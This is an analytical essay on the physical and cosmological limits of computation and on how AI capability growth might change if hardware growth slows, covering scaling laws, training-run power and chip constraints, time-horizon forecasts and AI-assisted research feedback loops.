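The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which limits how much matter anyone can reach. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine machines that spread outward at nearly the speed of light, convert all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, the expansion carries objects away too fast for light to reach them. A machine that goes more than halfway to the horizon can never send anything back, so only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is useful. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on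 average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5×10^67 joules. Allowing for the matter that still slows the expansion would roughly double this.

An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, because its horizon gives off faint radiation. It is about 3×10^-30 K, and cooling a computer below it would take a constant supply of energy. Dividing the 3.5×10^67 joules by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35×10^120 bits. To within the factor of two, this is the most information any civilization could process in one place over the whole future.

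Krauss and Starkman's limit of roughly 10^120 bits is close to the number of operations that Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates the universe could have performed so far. Their 600-year limit on Moore's law follows from that number of bits, since doubling every 18 months gives about 400 doublings in 600 years, and 2^400 is roughly 10^120.

This result assumes that the energy driving the acceleration stays constant. If it grew stronger, the limit would be much tighter. If it faded away, as some recent galaxy surveys tentatively suggest it might, the minimum temperature would disappear, and so would this version of the limit.

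### Dyson's case for endless computation

In "Time Without End" (1979), Freeman Dyson made the one serious case that computation might have no limit. He considered a universe that expands forever and cools toward absolute zero. As it cools, erasing a bit takes less energy, so a civilization that waits can do more computation with the energy it has left.

Suppose it spends half its remaining energy in each active period and runs at half the temperature of the period before. Each period uses half as much energy as the last, but each joule does twice as much computation, so the amount of computation per period stays the same. As a fraction of the original supply, the energy spent is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 1, while the total computation grows without limit.

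The hard part is getting rid of heat. In Dyson's model, which Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, restate, a living system's power use falls with the square of its temperature, but the heat it can radiate falls with the cube. Below some temperature, it would overheat. Dyson's answer was hibernation, in which life thinks for part of the time and radiates heat all the time. If the temperature T falls as t^-p, where t is time, and life stays awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T, then:

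- total thought grows with the integral of t^-2p, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2
- total energy grows with the integral of t^-3p, which is finite if p is more than 1/3

Any p between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore allows an unlimited amount of thought on a finite amount of energy. If p is 0.4, total thought grows as t^0.2, so it doubles each time the span that life has lasted grows 32-fold.

Krauss and Starkman raise several objections. The simplest is that there is a minimum temperature, so the energy needed to erase a bit cannot keep falling, and a finite energy supply allows only a finite number of erasures. Dyson acknowledged that accelerating expansion changes his analysis. Even without acceleration, anything that hibernates needs an alarm clock to wake it, and the clock uses energy and will eventually break over endless time. Radiators also stop working well once the energy of thermal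 motion falls below the gaps between a system's energy levels.

Krauss and Starkman argue that reversible computing can't get around this forever, even though a machine that never erases has no fixed minimum energy per step. Their reason is that anyone can collect only a finite amount of matter, which can hold only a finite memory. A machine with N bits has 2^N possible states, so if it follows fixed rules and takes in nothing new, it must eventually repeat itself. To learn anything new once its memory is full, it has to erase something. This is the objection I expect to survive a change in cosmology, because it doesn't depend on dark energy.

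Even if Dyson's scheme worked, it would not support a forecast of growing capacity. Hardware growth means an increase in the rate of computation, and under his scheme that rate would fall toward zero even as the total grew without limit.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, adds up the room for improvement in hardware and software. It measures both in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better software. The paper, which Forethought calls a rough research note, sets aside human constraints such as regulation.

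| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips, current technology | 2 | Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly 200-fold improvement |
| Better chips, near the Landauer limit | 6, including those 2 | 3×10^19 FLOP per joule, compared with 10^13 today |
| More chips, energy collected on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| More chips, all the Sun's energy | 9 more | A billion times the energy collected on Earth |
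| Better software | 12 | 5 to match human learning, then 4 to 10 beyond it |

Software alone gives 12 orders of magnitude, and better chips raise the total to 18. Adding more chips raises it to 23 if they run on energy collected on Earth, or to 32 if they use all of the Sun's energy.

The estimate that chips can improve by six orders of magnitude looks too high for ordinary logic. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, roughly the difference between its two 8-bit inputs and its one 8-bit output. But an ordinary multiplier also erases bits at its internal gates, and would need reversible logic to erase only ten. If each operation takes 30 to 3,000 dependable switches, the maximum efficiency is between 8×10^14 and 8×10^16 FLOP per joule, which leaves room to improve by two to four orders of magnitude.

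Forethought's energy estimate assumes collecting 3,000 times today's energy supply, which would take about half of all the sunlight that reaches the ground. It also assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity grows a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. But the chips sold by the end of 2025 would use nearly 0.6%, so reaching 10–30% now means growing 18- to 53-fold. Still, Forethought's limit implies one to three million gigawatts for AI, and the heat limit in *GATE* implies 1.6 million. Adding the corrected range for chips to the five for energy gives seven to nine orders of magnitude in total, in line with *GATE*.

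The arithmetic behind the nine orders of magnitude from space is sound, but it assumes that someone builds most of a Dyson sphere.

Software is the most speculative part. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train and that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24, a gap of five orders of magnitude. If GPT-6 Astra followed the usual growth in training compute from Grok 4, it took about 3×10^27 FLOP, which would narrow the gap to three and a half orders of magnitude. The comparison also assumes that each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's. The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from judgments about how much better than the brain an algorithm could be. *GATE* sets its default software ceiling lower, at four or five orders of magnitude, and allows a range from a 50-fold gain to eight orders of magnitude.

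### How soon steady growth would reach each ceiling

In March 2026 the world had computing hardware equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, which could perform 4×10^22 FLOP/s, or 1.3×10^30 FLOP a year. The central limit in *GATE* is 8.2 orders of magnitude higher. The gap would be nearly nine orders of magnitude if measured from an older estimate that *GATE* cites, of at most 3×10^29 FLOP a year in 2023. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from its March 2026 level, it would reach the limit in about 21 years, in late 2046.

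| Ceiling | Size | Orders of magnitude above March 2026 | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's heat, low end of *GATE* | 8.6×10^34 FLOP a year | 4.8 | 12 | 27 |
| Earth's heat, central value | 2×10^38 FLOP a year | 8.2 | 21 | 47 |
| Earth's heat, high end | 5×10^41 FLOP a year | 11.6 | 29 | 66 |
| The Sun, at the CMOS ceiling | 1.8×10^42 FLOP/s | 19.7 | 49 | 112 |
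| The Sun, at the Landauer limit | up to 5×10^45 FLOP/s | 23.1 | 58 | 131 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 5.4×10^50 operations/s | 28.1 | 71 | 160 |
| Krauss and Starkman's limit | 1.35×10^120 bits in total | about 90 | about 225 | about 510 |

The last two rows count each simple operation or bit as one FLOP, which makes the ceilings look slightly farther away than they are. The H100 figures are also for 8-bit arithmetic, while the CMOS ceiling is for 4-bit. These errors hardly matter, because at this growth rate a ceiling a thousand times higher would be reached only seven and a half years later.

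If 2.5-fold annual growth continued until 2075, computers would by then use the Sun's entire output, even with the best chips that CMOS is likely to allow. Spreading to other stars could not sustain that rate for long, because nothing travels faster than light. A civilization that expands in all directions at light speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out, so after a century its territory grows only 3% a year.

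The estimate of 21 years to reach the Earth's heat limit is too long, because it assumes that chips reach their efficiency ceiling by then. Data centers would have to become several thousand times as efficient as they are now, but improving by 30% a year for 21 years would make them only about 250 times as efficient. Power use would have to grow 1.92-fold a year in the meantime. From 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach *GATE*'s limit of 1.6 million gigawatts around 2042, when computing capacity would be only 2–3% of the central limit.

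Electricity supply would limit growth much earlier, since on the same trend AI would use as much electricity in 2033 or 2034 as the whole world generates today. The planet's heat budget is irrelevant to a forecast that ends in 2030 or 2035, unless power plants are built far faster than anyone has proposed.

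## What happens to AI progress when hardware growth slows

AI could keep improving after hardware growth slows. Developers could give one model a larger share of their chips, train it for longer, or write software that reaches the same result with less computation. How much these methods would help depends on how much of past progress came from hardware, and on whether software can keep improving without more hardware.

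### What ten times more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. As training compute C rises, loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to many training runs.

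Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives a slope of about 0.05 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), ignoring the floor. At that slope, ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times more. Including a floor changes the effect of a tenfold increase only slightly. If the floor made up half of today's loss, the exponent b would have to be about 0.1 to produce the same slope. Ten times more compute would then remove 21% of the loss above the floor, or about 10% of the total.

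Small reductions in loss, such as 11%, have come with large gains in what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a model's ECI score rises 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

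Better software works like extra hardware, so forecasters combine the two into a measure called effective compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold in a year and software improves so that the same result takes a third of the compute, effective compute grows about 12-fold, which corresponds to a gain of about 16 ECI points.

The table shows the results of the same formula when hardware grows more slowly. In the middle column, software efficiency keeps tripling every year, and in the last column its growth slows in proportion to hardware growth.

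| Growth in training compute per year | ECI points per year if software keeps its pace | ECI points per year if software slows too |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 16 | 16 |
| 2.5-fold | 13 | 11 |
| 1.5-fold | 10 | 5 |
| None | 7 | 0 |

Much of the disagreement among forecasters comes down to which of these columns is closer to the truth.

### How long training runs can keep growing

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It made conservative estimates of the power, chips and data available by then, and assumed that one developer could get 10–40% of the power and chips. It then calculated the largest run that could finish in two to nine months. It also accounted for the latency wall, the limit that delays between operations place on a single run.

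| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. A run that size would use 400 times the compute of Grok 4.

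The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 GW. Epoch AI expected US data centers to have 30 GW for AI in 2030, of which the company with the most power could use about 8 GW for one run.

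Two years later, those supply estimates look low. If the United States had half of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025, it already had 15 GW. Chip supply is also on track. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, not far below Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million for March 2026. If Epoch AI's figure keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the 100 million H100-equivalents it expected for training would be an eighth of the total in March 2030.

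The assumption that training runs would get longer has held up worst. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites reports that frontier training runs had settled at about two months, slightly less than Llama's 72 days. Epoch AI's forecast with EPRI the same year described many runs of more than 100 days, so the evidence conflicts. Without the threefold increase in run length, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 17 GW instead of 6 GW, and 8 GW would support only about 10^29 FLOP.

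Epoch AI estimates that developers could use up the public stock of human-written text, between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens, before 2030. This has become less of a worry because models can now generate much of their own training material by attempting problems with checkable answers. To train its R1 model, DeepSeek started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, and the model produced trillions more during training. Generating and checking that text takes compute, so progress now depends more closely on hardware. It is still uncertain how well this method works for skills that are hard to check.

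*AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest training runs will reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, half of what Epoch AI had judged feasible. The report describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of the time, although it is only 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. It forecasts that the computing cluster for such a run will cost about $200 billion. It finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, but lists three things that could break the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of AI research.

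Training runs can also grow faster than the industry's total capacity for some years. According to Epoch AI, a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity in 2025, so its share can grow at most 40-fold. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and total capacity grows 2.5-fold, one run would use all the capacity after seven and a half years. Developers would have to stop outpacing total capacity well before then, because they also need chips for experiments and customers, and their competitors need chips too.

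Data centers under construction could keep training compute growing on trend until about the start of 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, they could perform 1.5×10^28 FLOP in two months. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it would reach 1.7×10^28 FLOP by then.

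At that rate, training runs would reach 2×10^29 FLOP around October 2029. If training compute instead grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as sales of AI computing capacity are growing, training runs would reach that size in early 2032. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening because public data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

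### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

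They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that developers improve software only by running experiments, which also take compute. Progress in software then follows the standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the long run, software efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. One estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so ten times as much compute for experiments would eventually make software about nine times as efficient.

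Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times more training compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 if the software stays the same. If compute for experiments also grows tenfold, the resulting software gains raise that multiple to nearly eight. Since both effects come from compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, as shown in the last column of the earlier table.

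Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay grows from four years to seven. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. The dates come from a trend that ended in 2025, so the lengths of the delays are more useful than the dates.

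Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which share the same software within each family but differ in training compute. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about a 10,000-fold range, though it leveled off somewhat at the highest compute levels. If the leveling off is real, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

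Two model families are weak evidence for forecasts that run into the 2030s. The results also depend on the assumption that compute is the only input to software research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%. But the assumption rules out AI systems doing enough research themselves to make up for a shortage of chips.

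### Whether software can carry progress alone

Estimates of how fast software improves vary too much to show how AI progress would change if hardware growth slowed. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which over five years would compound to gains of about 8-fold and 100,000-fold. The low estimates cover only pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, while the 10-fold estimate also covers later stages. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year for the whole process, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

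Some software gains may also appear only when developers have more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found pretraining efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate this dependence with an extreme formula, in which capability equals compute T multiplied by either T or software efficiency A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 100 to 10,000 doesn't increase capability until the developer buys more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that developers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute, and might find different methods if chips became scarce.

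Experiments already take most of the compute that developers use for research. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would therefore have to choose its experiments more carefully. Nobody knows to what extent better researchers, human or artificial, could make up for fewer experiments. An attempt to estimate this from changes in wages and chip prices was inconclusive.

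Software gains are easier to see in the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues try to remove both effects in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* and estimate that efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold a year, though they call this work in progress. These figures measure how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, and the best models could improve much more slowly.

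Epoch AI's *Data Insights* similarly reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The comparison, which is based on an index of measured performance and on chip sales, implies that each unit of rated compute handled about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Faster memory and better links between chips probably account for part of this gain, so software's contribution was probably less than 1.8-fold. Such gains would reduce the effect of a slowdown in chip sales for a few years, but they are limited because chips cannot exceed their rated speed.

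### The case for slowing from 2027

Ord expects progress to slow even if hardware keeps growing, because he thinks extra compute will produce smaller gains. His main example is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. RL turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

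Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to compare two ways of improving them. Letting a model think 100 times as long typically raised its score on a test from about 20% to 80%. The same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute.

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because developers started with so little RL. If RL compute equals 1% of pretraining compute, raising it tenfold increases the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for Grok 4, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expects another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Further gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking,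 which increases the compute needed for every answer.

In February 2026, Ord predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks adding compute will become roughly half as important as it has been since 2020. He does not claim progress will stop, and he accepts that developers may find a new way to use compute when the present ones run out, as they did with RL.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly and that the data on RL are thin. The point about cost answers part of Ord's argument well. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, then within two or three years an ability that needs 100 times as much thinking as a current one will cost as little as the current one does today. But falling prices do not make RL more productive, and some of the fall comes from hardware improvements,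 which a slowdown would reduce.

The complaint about thin data is also fair, since Ord relies on a few charts from one company, and the training curves all come from a single mathematics competition. His arithmetic about total training compute is more secure because it holds for any method that starts small and grows tenfold at a time. His prediction is mainly about 2027 and later, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute it.

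### The case for a feedback loop in software

People who expect progress to continue or accelerate point out that AI systems now do some of the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in hardware or human staff. The condition is:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

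The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives 1. The last term is 6.5, the number of ECI points from the scaling estimate. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is at most about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had by then gained 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's own impressions.

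This result depends on how fast software improves. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below 9%. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore remains possible under the available estimates, but only if the highest efficiency estimate and the staff's own optimistic figure are both right.

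The feedback from AI into AI research is probably getting stronger. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, the company's 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. Heavy use shows that researchers find the agents worthwhile, but it doesn't measure discoveries. The agents also run on chips that OpenAI could otherwise use for experiments, so a hardware shortage would limit the agents too.

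Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief accelerations of this kind because AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

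In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. But Clark was predicting automation, and automated research might not accelerate if ideas became harder to find or chips ran short.

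### Whether AI can speed up hardware itself

I. J. Good's argument that machines could design better machines applies to chips as well as software. AI could help engineers find more efficient circuits, finish designs sooner and get more working chips from each wafer. That would raise the practical limits on hardware, though not the physical ones.

Faster chip design could help a great deal. A large Nvidia die has become about 1.45 times as fast each year since 2022. If AI doubled that pace, dies would become 2.1 times as fast each year, and the number of wafers for AI would have to grow only about 20% a year to sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in capacity. That is less than the 30% annual growth ASML plans for its lithography machines. If energy efficiency also improved twice as fast, power use would have to grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.92-fold. CMOS would then reach its estimated efficiency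 ceiling in about 11 years instead of 22.

Chips on sale in 2026 show no such acceleration. Their efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic has improved at close to the usual pace. This is weak evidence against the argument, because chips take years to design and any help from the latest AI systems would show up later. But Cunningham and colleagues collected their productivity figures from software work and left the hardware industry to future research.

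Chipmaking also has a long record of diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which found that steady progress takes ever more research effort. If AI doubled the productivity of chip engineers once, progress would speed up for a while and then slow again as the remaining problems got harder. AI would have to keep making engineers more productive to maintain the faster pace. Improvements in manufacturing yield have a firm ceiling. If 40 of the 60 dies on a wafer work, perfect manufacturing would increase output by 50%, and yield could not improve any further after that.

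Construction is the slowest part of the loop. At the usual pace, a fab begun at the end of 2026 would not be fully productive until about 2030. AI might shorten the planning and help engineers solve production problems sooner, but the owner still has to build the fab and wait for ASML's machines. Data centers also need sites and permits, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. Existing fabs can start using better chip designs sooner than new fabs can be built, so any boost from AI before 2030 would have to come mostly from getting more computation out of each wafer.
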